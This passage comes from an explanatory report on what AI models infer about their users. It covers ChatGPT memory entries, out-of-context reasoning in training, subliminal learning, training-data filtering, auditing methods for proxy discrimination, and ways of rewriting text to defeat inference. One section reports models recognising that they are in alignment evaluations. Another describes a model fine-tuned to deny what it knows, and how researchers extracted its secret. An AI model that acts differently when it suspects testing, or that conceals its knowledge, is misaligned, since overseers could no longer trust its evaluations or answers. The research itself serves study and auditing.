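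The 84% is the average proportion of an entry's words that also occur somewhere in the user's history, not a share of memories. That history includes earlier entries that ChatGPT had written itself. The overlap with only the message that triggered the entry was 47%. Shared words also don't guarantee that the user said what the entry states. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Every word of that entry could appear in the person's history even if they had never said that they liked the band.

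In a second test, which gives a better measure, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some ratings were low because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o couldn't see.

Most of the saved entries recorded what people had said, and users could view and delete them, so "secret profiling" is a poor description. But roughly one entry in seven was an inference, and even an accurate record of what someone said can be revealing. Garimella classed about 65% of the entries in the larger collection as mundane, but found others that listed drug names and doses, and one that contained a database password.

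Dash and colleagues also built a tool that predicts what ChatGPT would save from a message and suggests a less personal wording. It would change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?", for example. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged that at least 94% of the rewritten messages attributed less to the user than the originals, and human annotators found that about nine in ten still produced a useful answer. The test did not check whether a model could still infer the personal fact from the new wording, and someone who asks how to quit cannabis may well be using it.

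ChatGPT also had memory beyond the entries that Dash and colleagues counted. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on a user's past chats. Schneier (2025), in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, relays the programmer Simon Willison's account of the resulting summary, which users could print with a special prompt. The summary's headings included "Helpful User Insights". Dash and colleagues' figures do not cover this summary, which is more likely to contain inferences than a list of individual notes.

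OpenAI has since based the whole system on the background process. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how this process combines information from many conversations without being asked to remember anything, and revises old entries as time passes. The new version began to reach paying users in the United States in June 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works*. Users can now read and correct a page that summarises ChatGPT's memories of them. Because it is a summary, they can't tell from it whether it covers everything ChatGPT draws on.

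## Does leaving a fact out of the training data keep a model from inferring it?

Developers can withhold facts from a model's training data as well as from its prompts. OpenAI, for example, filters GPT-6 Astra's training data to reduce personal information. Suppose a developer deletes every sentence that states where a blogger lives. A search of the training data for the blogger's home town will find nothing, but the posts may still mention hook turns, late trams and a favourite beach. Those details would form a redundant encoding of the town, spread over many documents instead of many columns.

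To use these clues, a model would have to combine them during training, when nobody is asking it about the blogger. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) calls this kind of inference out-of-context reasoning and defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the text the model is working on. A simple case is a model that immediately names the winner of the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, which requires connecting two facts without writing down the year.

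### City 50337

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can piece together a fact that no training document states. They chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each city a randomly numbered codename, such as "City 50337". For each city, they generated about 5,000 training examples that gave the distance or compass direction between the codenamed city and a known one. One example gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 km.

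The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the unknown one, so no example could reveal the answer by naming a nearby city. The researchers also added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to exact figures it had memorised.

City 50337's distance from Sydney places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from another city gives a second circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which point is right. A person with a globe and some string could do this if they had the distances in front of them.

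Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, ten copies of GPT-3.5 on this small, specialised set of examples. They then asked the models which city each codename stood for, without giving examples in the prompt or letting them reason in writing. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. A model that had learned the five cities, but not which codename belonged to which, would have been right 20% of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a common food in the hidden city, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%.

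The inference seems to have happened during training. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in an ordinary GPT-3.5's prompt, again without written reasoning, the model essentially failed to identify the cities. A complete list of the fine-tuned models' run-time inputs would have contained only a question about a codename.

Four other tasks tested different kinds of hidden fact:

| What the training examples showed | What they never stated | How GPT-3.5 did |
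|---|---|---|
| Single flips of a biased coin | How often the coin lands heads | Low accuracy, but the probabilities it gave distinguished a 70% coin from an 80% coin for 22 of 24 fine-tuned models |
| Inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions | The formulas | Wrote most of the simple formulas correctly, but struggled with more complex ones |
| Inputs and outputs of two functions, mixed together and unnamed | Which two functions they were | Better than the baseline, but poor |
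| Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | The value of each hidden digit | Gave the right value an average probability of 80%, where guessing would give 50% |

The coin task most resembles inferring a personal attribute from many weak cues. One flip gives almost no evidence of a coin's bias, and telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

The models were much worse at combining several inferred facts. When they had to apply one hidden function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer anything as complicated as a dangerous laboratory method in this way. They also noted that their datasets were unusually helpful, with thousands of examples about one narrow subject, whereas ordinary training data would mix the clues in with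 many irrelevant documents. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so the ability may grow as models improve.

### Does it work on other models?

Treutlein and colleagues got similar results for the hidden digits with Llama 3. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model. When they fine-tuned all the layers, the model could hardly name any of the cities or functions. When they fine-tuned only one layer, it did well on a function and had some success with a city, depending on which layer they chose. They suspect that training every layer made the model fit the examples too closely. Whether a model makes the inference therefore depends on the details of training, and a developer cannot safely assume that it will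 or that it won't.

Wang and colleagues also found a simple explanation for this. Fine-tuning one layer had much the same effect as steering, because it added nearly the same direction to the activations each time and so pushed the model towards a concept it had already learned. Training such a direction from scratch, without changing the model's weights, also worked. On this account, GPT-3.5 already contained a great deal of information about Paris, and fine-tuning attached the codename to it, so the model did not have to build up a picture of Paris from distances.

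A model can also pick up a general setting that its examples imply. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a result from Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to give birds their 19th-century names. The model then acted as though it were from the 19th century in other ways too.

### A love of cats, passed on in numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one language model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything else, then fine-tuned another model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student became more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal, even though "three-digit numbers" would be an accurate description of its fine-tuning data. They called this subliminal learning.

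This differs from working out that City 50337 is Paris, where the distances imply the answer and any reader with a map could find it. A sequence such as 412, 533, 654 implies nothing about cats. The transfer worked mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model, which suggests that the numbers carried quirks of that network rather than a message other readers could decode. The student also acquired the preference for cats itself, not the fact that its teacher loved them.

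*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two findings from other researchers that may explain the transfer. One group proposed that making one token more likely unavoidably makes some unrelated tokens more likely, so a slight change in the choice of digits could also make "cat" more likely. Another showed that the preference does not transfer if training skips the places where teacher and student would have predicted different digits.

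Experiments by Nief and colleagues show that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose capacity depends on a setting called its rank. The student, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After it trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the figure was 50.4% at rank 32, but 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. Fine-tuning the whole model instead of an add-on eliminated the effect.

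The wording around the question also mattered. The rank-32 student was trained with a standard instruction that began by identifying it as Qwen. Without that instruction, it mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. But a rank-8 student trained and tested with "ChatGPT" in place of "Qwen" mentioned them in 97.9%.

"Artifact" may be too dismissive a word for results like that. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies to those models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Either way, subliminal learning is a reason to distrust descriptions of training data as a guide to a model's preferences, but it is not evidence that a model can infer a deleted fact.

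### Leaving out a whole subject

The best evidence that omission can work comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Several leading developers had said they filter their training data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own models from scratch, with and without a filter, to compare them.

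The strictest filter used a list of technical terms drawn from about 24,000 papers on the subject. It deleted any document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the last stage, a milder version used a second program to keep flagged documents that were probably harmless.

The researchers then asked questions about harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous knowledge. The standard multiple-choice test was a poor measure, because a program that always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made another version in which the models rated each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably suffer.

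It was also hard to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. Developers usually try to suppress dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it, and a few hundred steps of further training can typically bring it back. The filtered models still substantially resisted learning it after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much training in absolute terms, and they think an attacker's main obstacle would be getting enough good text.

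But the filtered models still answered well when the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt and asked about its contents. A model with web search could find such an abstract itself. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of the forbidden subject, made the models worse at using the abstracts. However, no combination of defences withstood both retraining and an abstract in the prompt.

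### When omission works

The apparent conflict between *Deep Ignorance* and *Connecting the Dots* can be reconciled by how much related evidence each left in the training data. Treutlein and colleagues left out only the link between a codename and a famous city, and supplied thousands of clues to it. O'Brien and colleagues removed a whole specialised subject and deliberately deleted too much, which also removed many of the clues. As with run-time inputs, a model can't learn more about a fact than its training data contain, so leaving a fact out works when little of the remaining data implies it.

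That condition is hard to check, because a search for the fact itself won't find the clues. A stronger model may also infer more from them. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were not competitive even with other open models of their size, so their failure to infer the missing information doesn't show that a leading model would fail.

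O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into producing harmful replies.

If they are right, filtering is a poor way to stop a model from inferring personal attributes. Even if a developer deleted every document about hook turns, a model could still recognise Melbourne from a tram route or a football club, and with web search it could look up the hook turn. Cues to age and sex would be even harder to remove, since they include ordinary writing habits found throughout the training data. Filtering has a better chance of protecting a fact about one private person, if only a few documents mention or imply it.

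### Inferring that a test is under way

Models can also infer facts about their own situation. Researchers who test a model's behavior generally don't tell it that the situation is artificial, but a model trained on descriptions of such tests may infer this from an unlikely story or a conveniently placed password. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could also infer it from scattered facts in its fine-tuning data, as GPT-3.5 did with the cities.

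The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it a chance to misbehave.

The 96% counts every case in which the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not it was sure. Every case was a test, so a model that always suspected one would have scored 100%. To find out how well the model can tell tests from real use, researchers would also need to know how often it suspects a test in real use. If it did so in 48% of ordinary conversations, a suspicion would only double the odds that a test was under way, but if it did so in 1%, a suspicion would multiply the odds by 96.

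Anthropic's own measure is stricter, which helps explain its lower figure. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) describes how an investigator reviews each transcript using readings of the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A transcript scores 6 or more only if the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to something it chose or did. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the model suspected a test but the suspicion made no visible difference, the transcript would not count towards the 43%, though it could count towards a figure like the Institute's 96%.

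## What tests show what a model infers?

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the limits, replied that it had no information about applicants' gender or marital status. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) calls this defence "fairness through unawareness", which Dwork and colleagues criticised under the name "fairness through blindness".

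The bank's reply covered only the model's inputs, so it did not show whether an applicant's sex could be recovered from the other inputs, whether the model represented it, or whether the credit limits reflected it.

### Why not ask the model?

The easiest way to test what a chatbot has inferred is to ask it, which isn't possible with a credit model. The chatbot's answer may be wrong. The models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested rarely named a user's race when asked, even after conversations that changed what the models wrote about the user.

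In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created an extreme case by fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The training data consisted of 500 questions with answers that suited a user of one gender, plus examples in which the model refused to reveal what it knew. One version learned to treat every user as a woman. When a user asked it, "Just between us, what's my gender?", it replied that it had no information about that. But when it had to choose between two answers, only one of them right for a woman, it did about as well as an ordinary Gemma whose prompt stated the user's gender.

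The researchers got the model to reveal its secret most reliably by writing the start of its reply themselves ("My secret is:") or by having it write the user's side of the conversation. Reading its activations also helped, but less. The experiment shows that a model's denial is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge, and that questions whose answers depend on the attribute are a better test. The researchers had trained this model to deny what it knew, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary chatbots do the same.

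### Can the inputs reveal the attribute?

To test whether an attribute is recoverable, an auditor trains a separate classifier to predict it from the listed inputs, then tests that classifier on people who were not in its training data. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) score such predictions by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for each group. On the plumbers' forum with 90 men and 10 women, a program that labels everyone "male" mislabels all of the women and none of the men. Its balanced error rate is 50%, no better than tossing a coin, although its accuracy is 90%. The program that found five of the women and mislabelled five men has a balanced error rate of about 28%.

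To audit the Apple Card, an auditor could collect the credit records of people whose sex is known and train a classifier to predict sex from them. If the classifier did well, that would prove that anyone with similar data could infer sex from the records, but not that Goldman Sachs's model used this information. If the classifier did badly, a better one might still succeed.

### Does the model encode it?

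The test for representation is to compare a probe with a classifier that sees only the raw input. The same comparison undermined the probes behind the chatbot dashboard. Garg turns it into a general measure. The input-only classifier's score is the floor, the best score that the full input allows is the ceiling, and the probe's result is the share of the gap between them that it covers:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

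One of Garg's examples concerns whether language models represent the truth of a statement. On statements that compare two numbers, a classifier that uses only the wording is right at least 97% of the time, so a probe's score of 99% is very little evidence that the model represents truth. A harder test is to train both the classifier and the probes on the number statements, then test them on Spanish–English translations, where the old wording cues are useless. The classifier drops to 49%, while the published probes still score 97%. That is 48 of the 51 points between the classifier's score and 100%, or 94%.

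This design would also work for personal attributes. Researchers could train a probe for age on users who talk about work and test it on users who talk about food, after checking that a classifier that uses only word counts, trained on the first group, fails on the second.

An attribute can be plain in the text but hard to find in the activations. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports probes on Llama 3.2 3B, using 2,068 samples from a set of prompts signed with a name. One probe distinguished language associated with women from language associated with men 98.8% of the time, but this result needs a baseline, since a word counter might do just as well. A probe for the gender of the name in the signature was right only 71.7% of the time, and a simple table of names would probably beat that. A different sort of probe might find more, so a poor score doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.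 Researchers also try steering, because a probe can score well on information the model doesn't use.

### Does it affect the output?

An outsider can test whether a cue affects a model's answers by sending the same request in two versions that differ only in that cue, such as the name at the end. They should send each version several times, because chatbots vary their answers even when the request is identical. If the answers differ more between versions than within them, the cue affects the output. This doesn't show that the model used the cue to infer the user's sex. For example, a message with an emoji might get a warmer reply simply because the message is warmer. And finding that one cue has no effect doesn't show whether other cues do.

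Auditors can also compare outcomes for real people in different groups, as New York's financial regulator did when it investigated the Apple Card. Sex was not an input, but the regulator still had to check for disparate impact, in which a neutral policy produces unequal outcomes for a protected group. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department's staff used regression to analyse the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of intentional discrimination and no disparate-impact violations.

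The bank could also explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department, citing factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Many complainants thought that spouses who share their finances should get the same terms, but the spouses' credit histories typically differed, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Cardholders had little insight into how the bank set their terms, and at first they had to wait six months to appeal.

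What a regression can rule out depends on which characteristics it holds equal. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have the same incomes and debts, and 80 of the women and 20 of the men hold a department-store card. A model gives people with a store card a limit of $4,000 and everyone else $10,000, so the women's average limit is $5,200 and the men's is $8,800. An auditor who compares people with equal incomes and debts finds a gap of $3,600, but one who also holds store cards equal finds no gap, even if the model relies on the cards only because they indicate sex.

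If the comparison holds every input equal, the model always passes, because a model that isn't given an applicant's sex must treat two applicants with identical inputs alike, whatever it infers from those inputs. Holding too little equal causes the opposite error, because a real difference in ability to repay then looks like discrimination. The department's report doesn't list the characteristics it held equal or give the regression's figures, so readers can't tell how well the comparison could detect a proxy like the store card. The report does acknowledge that lawful inputs such as income and credit history can carry past discrimination into present decisions.

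### A two-line rule

Comparing groups can also miss a deliberately disguised inference. In 2012 the retailer Target drew criticism for using customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to explain "proxy use". A program has proxy use of an attribute if it contains an intermediate computation whose result is strongly associated with the attribute and affects the program's output.

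This rule is adapted from one of their examples:

1. U = the customer bought prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion.
2. Send baby adverts if U is true and the customer usually looks at adverts, or if U is false and the customer usually ignores them.

Suppose that the shop has 1,000 customers, 100 of them pregnant, and that U is true for exactly those 100. Half of the pregnant customers and half of the others usually look at adverts. The rule sends baby adverts to 50 of the 100 pregnant customers and 450 of the 900 others. That is half of each group, so comparing outcomes shows no difference between them. But the 450 ignore their adverts, so practically everyone who looks at a baby advert is pregnant.

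Datta and colleagues' definition covers this case. They score association from 0 to 1 by how well the computation and the attribute predict each other. Here each predicts the other perfectly, so U scores 1. To measure influence, they replace each customer's value of U with that of a randomly chosen customer and count how often the decision changes. Under this rule, the decision changes whenever the two values differ, which happens 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). An auditor sets a threshold for each measure and flags any computation that exceeds both.

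If line 2 did not mention U, U's influence would be zero and the rule would have no proxy use, even though the shop's records would still reveal who was pregnant. Datta and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee that a company with detailed records cannot make such inferences, and they ask only that its programs "simulate ignorance" of the attribute.

Researchers trained a decision tree on the Adult census data to predict income without marital status. Their method flagged the column for family relationship, an obvious proxy for marital status. When they deleted that column and retrained the tree, a new, weaker proxy appeared, which combined age, sex and capital losses. Instead of deleting a column, their software can replace the computation that acts as a proxy with a constant, which leaves most of the tree unchanged.

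A person still has to decide which proxies are acceptable. In a model that predicted which pupils' grades would suffer, the method flagged short study time as a proxy for drinking alcohol. Datta and colleagues judged it appropriate for the model to use study time, because study time clearly matters to grades.

The method requires access to the program itself. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on how outputs depend on inputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements at once, so their definition depends on how the program is written. The method can therefore classify two programs differently even if they always give the same outputs. Their software handles decision trees, linear models and similar programs, which have readable steps. A large language model has no such readable steps, and the nearest equivalent is to combine a probe with steering.

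### Influence through other columns

Adler and colleagues measure an attribute's indirect influence without access to the model's internals. They alter the other columns as little as possible until nobody can predict the attribute from them. They then run the unchanged model on the altered data and take any drop in its accuracy as the attribute's indirect influence. To remove sex from an income column, for example, they would match women and men by income rank within each sex. If the median income is $40,000 for women and $50,000 for men, they would change both the woman's and the man's income at those medians to $45,000, and do the same at every other rank.

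Methods that alter one column at a time can't guarantee to remove all the information about a trait such as sex. The pair of columns described earlier, a coin flip and a "same or different" entry, would pass through unchanged because neither column alone varies with sex, even though the two together reveal it.

In *Disentangling Influence*, Marx, Phillips and colleagues measure an attribute's indirect influence for each person as well as overall. They train a neural network to split a record into the attribute and a remainder that is independent of it. They can then change the attribute, rebuild the record so that the attribute's proxies change too, and see how this affects the audited model's output. They tested this on a model that adds two numbers, x and y, using data that also contained columns for 2x and 2y. A standard method correctly found that the model did not use 2x, while theirs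 gave 2x the same influence as x because each column determines the other.

That is the intended result, but it also shows why indirect influence does not prove inference, since the model never calculated 2x. Similarly, if men in some country have longer credit histories than women, sex will have an indirect influence on any model that rewards long histories, even if the model does nothing that resembles estimating sex. The method also sometimes attributed influence to a column of random noise when it used a network that had learned to separate the columns imperfectly.

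### Showing people the inference

All these tests are for auditors. A company could also tell people directly what its model has inferred about them and which inputs led to those inferences. *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues, 2015) proposes adding a "cloaking device" that lets users withhold those inputs from the model. For example, a Facebook user could hide a Like from the model but leave it visible to friends.

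The device looks for the smallest set of Likes that, if hidden, would have prevented the inference. In a simple model, each Like adds a fixed number of points to a score. If the model targets everyone who scores above 5, and a user scores 7, hiding one Like worth 3 points is enough to prevent the targeting.

Chen and colleagues tested how many Likes users must hide to avoid being targeted for a trait, using data on 164,883 Americans. They rebuilt the models that Kosinski and colleagues had used to predict traits from Likes, and assumed that an advertiser targets the top 10% of scores for each trait. Targeted users had to hide fewer than ten Likes on average, or about 2% to 3% of their total, to drop out of that group. Wrong inferences were generally easier to block. Users correctly identified as Muslim had to hide 28 Likes on average, compared with three for those wrongly identified as Muslim.

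When Chen and colleagues switched to naive Bayes, users had to hide 57 Likes on average, or 15% of their total, and people identified as Muslim had to hide half. Naive Bayes treats every cue as independent evidence. It would count large-print crosswords and other large-print purchases as two separate signs of age, so a customer would have to hide both. The models' AUC was only about 5% lower on average, so a company could offer its users this control and make it very tedious to use while losing little accuracy.

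The protection also wears off, because people go on liking the same sorts of things. Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, found that after hiding the Likes responsible, more than 80% of the people a model would target as Republicans later became targets again. Hiding whole groups of related Likes protected people for considerably longer, but it also made the model worse at inferring things users might want it to know, such as personality traits that help it recommend music or news.

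### The missing labels

Nearly all these tests require people whose attribute the auditor already knows. Adler et al. and Datta et al. both assume that the auditor's data includes the attribute. Goldman Sachs said it did not have this information, and the regulator's report does not explain how its staff knew which applicants were women. The staff might have estimated this from first names.

Estimated labels usually make a gap look smaller. If an auditor compares equal numbers of men and women and mislabels 10% of each group at random, a true difference of 10 percentage points in approval rates appears as 8. A company could avoid such errors by collecting the attribute for audits, but it would then hold sensitive data that could leak.

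### What explanations give away

Explanations can also leak sensitive information. Anyone looking over a user's shoulder could see from a list of Likes to hide what the model had inferred. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, studied a less obvious leak, from explanations that score how much each input contributed to a prediction. They trained models without race or sex, then trained a second classifier on people whose race and sex they knew, to predict these attributes from the explanations alone. Across four datasets and four explanation methods, the average F1 was 0.83 for race and 0.77 for sex.

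An F1 of 0.77 is unimpressive by itself, because always guessing "male" in a dataset where 68% of people are men gives an F1 of 0.81 for men. More importantly, the attacker in this experiment could choose the inputs, and anyone with the inputs and a set of labelled examples could train a classifier on them without any explanations. The leak matters more when the explanation reaches someone who has never seen the inputs, such as a contractor handling complaints about refused loans.

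## Can people rewrite their text so that the inference fails?

A Facebook user can hide one Like without changing the rest of a profile, but a writer has to change the text to hide a clue in it. If the commuter had complained about "waiting to turn" instead of "waiting for a hook turn", GPT-4 would probably not have named Melbourne. But to make that change, the commuter would have had to know which words revealed the city.

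Software that deletes names, places and dates often fails to prevent the inference. In the 2023 Reddit experiment, GPT-4 still inferred location more than half the time after a commercial Microsoft tool had removed such details. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of what the tool misses. In an invented comment by a head teacher in Cape Town, it masked "Belgian", "afternoon" and "principal" but left "yebo", a Zulu word for "yes" that is common in South African English. GPT-4 guessed South Africa. In a comment from Auckland, the tool masked "Maine" but left a remark about green-lipped mussels, which are native to New Zealand.

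Dialect and subject matter can reveal a writer's location even after every place name is removed, and habits such as using emojis can shift a model's estimate of a writer's sex. Sometimes two clues reveal the same fact. If someone writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now, a model can still work out their age from the iPhone's release date after "25" is deleted.

### Guess, rewrite, repeat

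Staab and colleagues' method, adversarial anonymisation, uses a language model to find the clues. One model reads the text, guesses the attribute and explains its guess. A second model receives the text, the guess and the explanation, and rewrites the passages that led to the guess. It is instructed to generalise but not to invent, so it may change "my husband" to "my partner" but not to "my wife". The first model then guesses again from the new version alone. The process repeats until the first model can no longer infer the attribute, or for a fixed number of rounds.

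In one of their examples, GPT-4 plays both parts. The invented comment, dated 2014, is by a 45-year-old joking about the fashions of their school days:

| Version | What the writer's school days "consisted of" | GPT-4's three guesses at the writer's age |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "teased bangs because everything's bigger in Texas" | 43, 44, 45 |
| After one round | "big hair because everything's bigger where I'm from" | 38, 40, 42 |
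| After two rounds | "a certain style because that was the trend" | 42, 45, 48 |
| After three rounds | the same words | 28, 32, 35 |

The first round also removed a reference to the late 1980s, and the second removed a mention of the Spice Girls. Yet GPT-4's guesses improved after the second round, because the comment still mentioned neon windbreakers and shoulder pads. The third round replaced the windbreakers with "certain fashion choices" and cut the shoulder pads. The guesses went badly wrong only after this round, when the joke about 1980s fashion no longer named any specific clothes.

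Staab and colleagues tested the method on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their earlier experiment. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after the Microsoft tool had masked them. Its accuracy was 45.3% after three rounds of the loop and 41.6% after five. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments without the explained guesses, five rounds gave less protection than two rounds with them.

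Some of the remaining 41.6% required no clue. Sex accounted for about 28% of the labels in the dataset, so someone who never read the comments could get at least 14% of all the labels right by always naming the more common sex. Other correct guesses came from the subject of a comment. When a woman wrote about shades of lipstick, the loop removed everything that stated her sex, and GPT-4 still guessed "female". Staab and colleagues leave open whether such a text counts as anonymised. To prevent the guess, the writer would have to write about something else.

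The loop hid cities much better than countries. After three rounds, GPT-4 got 1.3% of the city labels right, compared with 25% after the Microsoft tool. It got 46% of the country labels right after the loop and 59% after the tool.

To measure the loss of meaning, the researchers asked 50 people to compare invented comments with their anonymised versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for preserved meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three. The Microsoft tool's asterisks scored 0.47, so the loop preserved more meaning, in addition to protecting people better.

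### Making the model decline

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines rewriting with a different kind of defence. The rewriting part, TRACE, finds the words that receive the most attention in a small open model just before it guesses an attribute. It gives these words to the rewriting model, along with a step-by-step account of how the guess follows from the text. The other part, RPS, leaves the comment unchanged and adds a short piece of text to it. Software adjusts this added text by trial and error until a model declines to answer when asked about the comment's author.

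On four small open models, rewriting and the added text together cut accuracy from about 50% to below 5%. Rewriting alone left accuracy between 18% and 36%, while the added text alone brought it below 7%, so most of the drop came from refusals.

The evidence stays in the text even when a model refuses to guess. If a comment mentions a hook turn and ends with something that makes one model decline, a person can still read about the hook turn, and so can a model that ignores the ending. Yan and colleagues tested a version of this by having another model remove suspicious passages before the guessing began. The removal raised accuracy from 2% to 24% on one Llama model and from 0% to 34% on another, compared with 54% and 57% without any defence. A better clean-up would presumably bring accuracy closer to those undefended levels, since the original words are all still there.

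The method also needs the probabilities that the target model assigns to its next words, which the researchers used only for open models. Text adjusted for some open models also worked on others, but the researchers report no such test on closed models. They therefore tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro only on the rewritten comments, and the models' accuracy fell from about 70% to between 24% and 42%. When GPT-4o both rewrote the comments and guessed from them on one of the two datasets, the simpler loop of Staab and colleagues did about as well as TRACE.

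Rewriting helped more for some attributes than for others. When Llama 2 13B made the inferences, TRACE cut accuracy from 74% to 7% for location and from 79% to 53%, close to chance, for sex, but only from 51% to 41% for income.

### Rewriting by hand

Most people who write to a chatbot have only their own judgement to tell them what a model could infer from their text. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested that judgement in 240 adults in the United States. Each participant read four short invented comments, each of which revealed one of eight attributes, and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of the eight. Participants spotted the revealed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They were best at location (67%) and worst at occupation (21%). Daily chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

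The researchers then told participants which attribute the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer that attribute. The participants' rewrites prevented the inference in 28% of cases. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple prompt, succeeded in 50%. Rescriber, a tool for removing explicit personal details, succeeded in 24% when it replaced them with placeholders and 12% when it replaced them with more general words. The Rescriber figures count only the comments in which it found something to remove.

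Many of the failed rewrites changed the wording but kept the clue. In a comment by a taxi driver, one participant replaced "driving them around" with "gave them rides", and the model still inferred the occupation. Another participant, however, hid a qualification by changing "MBA" to "my degree". ChatGPT also left clues in its rewrites. For example, it turned a ghost story about Munich's Residenz into one about "a famous palace", but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls. A participant fooled the model by writing about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man instead.

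Wang and colleagues sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least successful. It appeared in 60% of the rewrites, and 37% of those worked. Replacing a detail with something more general worked in 67% of cases, and adding ambiguity worked in 71%, although only about 14 rewrites used ambiguity. The researchers had tried to choose equal numbers of successes and failures, so these figures help to compare the strategies but overstate how often any of them works. Even a more general word can leave enough information for the model to make the inference. When Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", the model still guessed that the writer was married.

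The participants had the rare advantage of being told what to hide. But the secrets weren't their own, so they may not have tried as hard as they would have with their own messages. Wang and colleagues conclude that "privacy protection cannot depend on user vigilance", and the 28% success rate among people who knew what to hide supports them. That rate is also a reason for caution about the rewording tool in the ChatGPT memory study.

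### False clues

A model's accuracy can fall because it has become unsure or because it has become confident of something false. Yan and colleagues give the example of a comment about James Bond films by "a bloke in Montreal". TRACE changed this phrase to "a person in a city", and the model then guessed that the writer was a woman, citing the comment's "emotional connection to movies" and expressive tone. The wrong guess lowers the model's accuracy, so it counts as a success for the rewrite, even though the model relied on a stereotype to make it.

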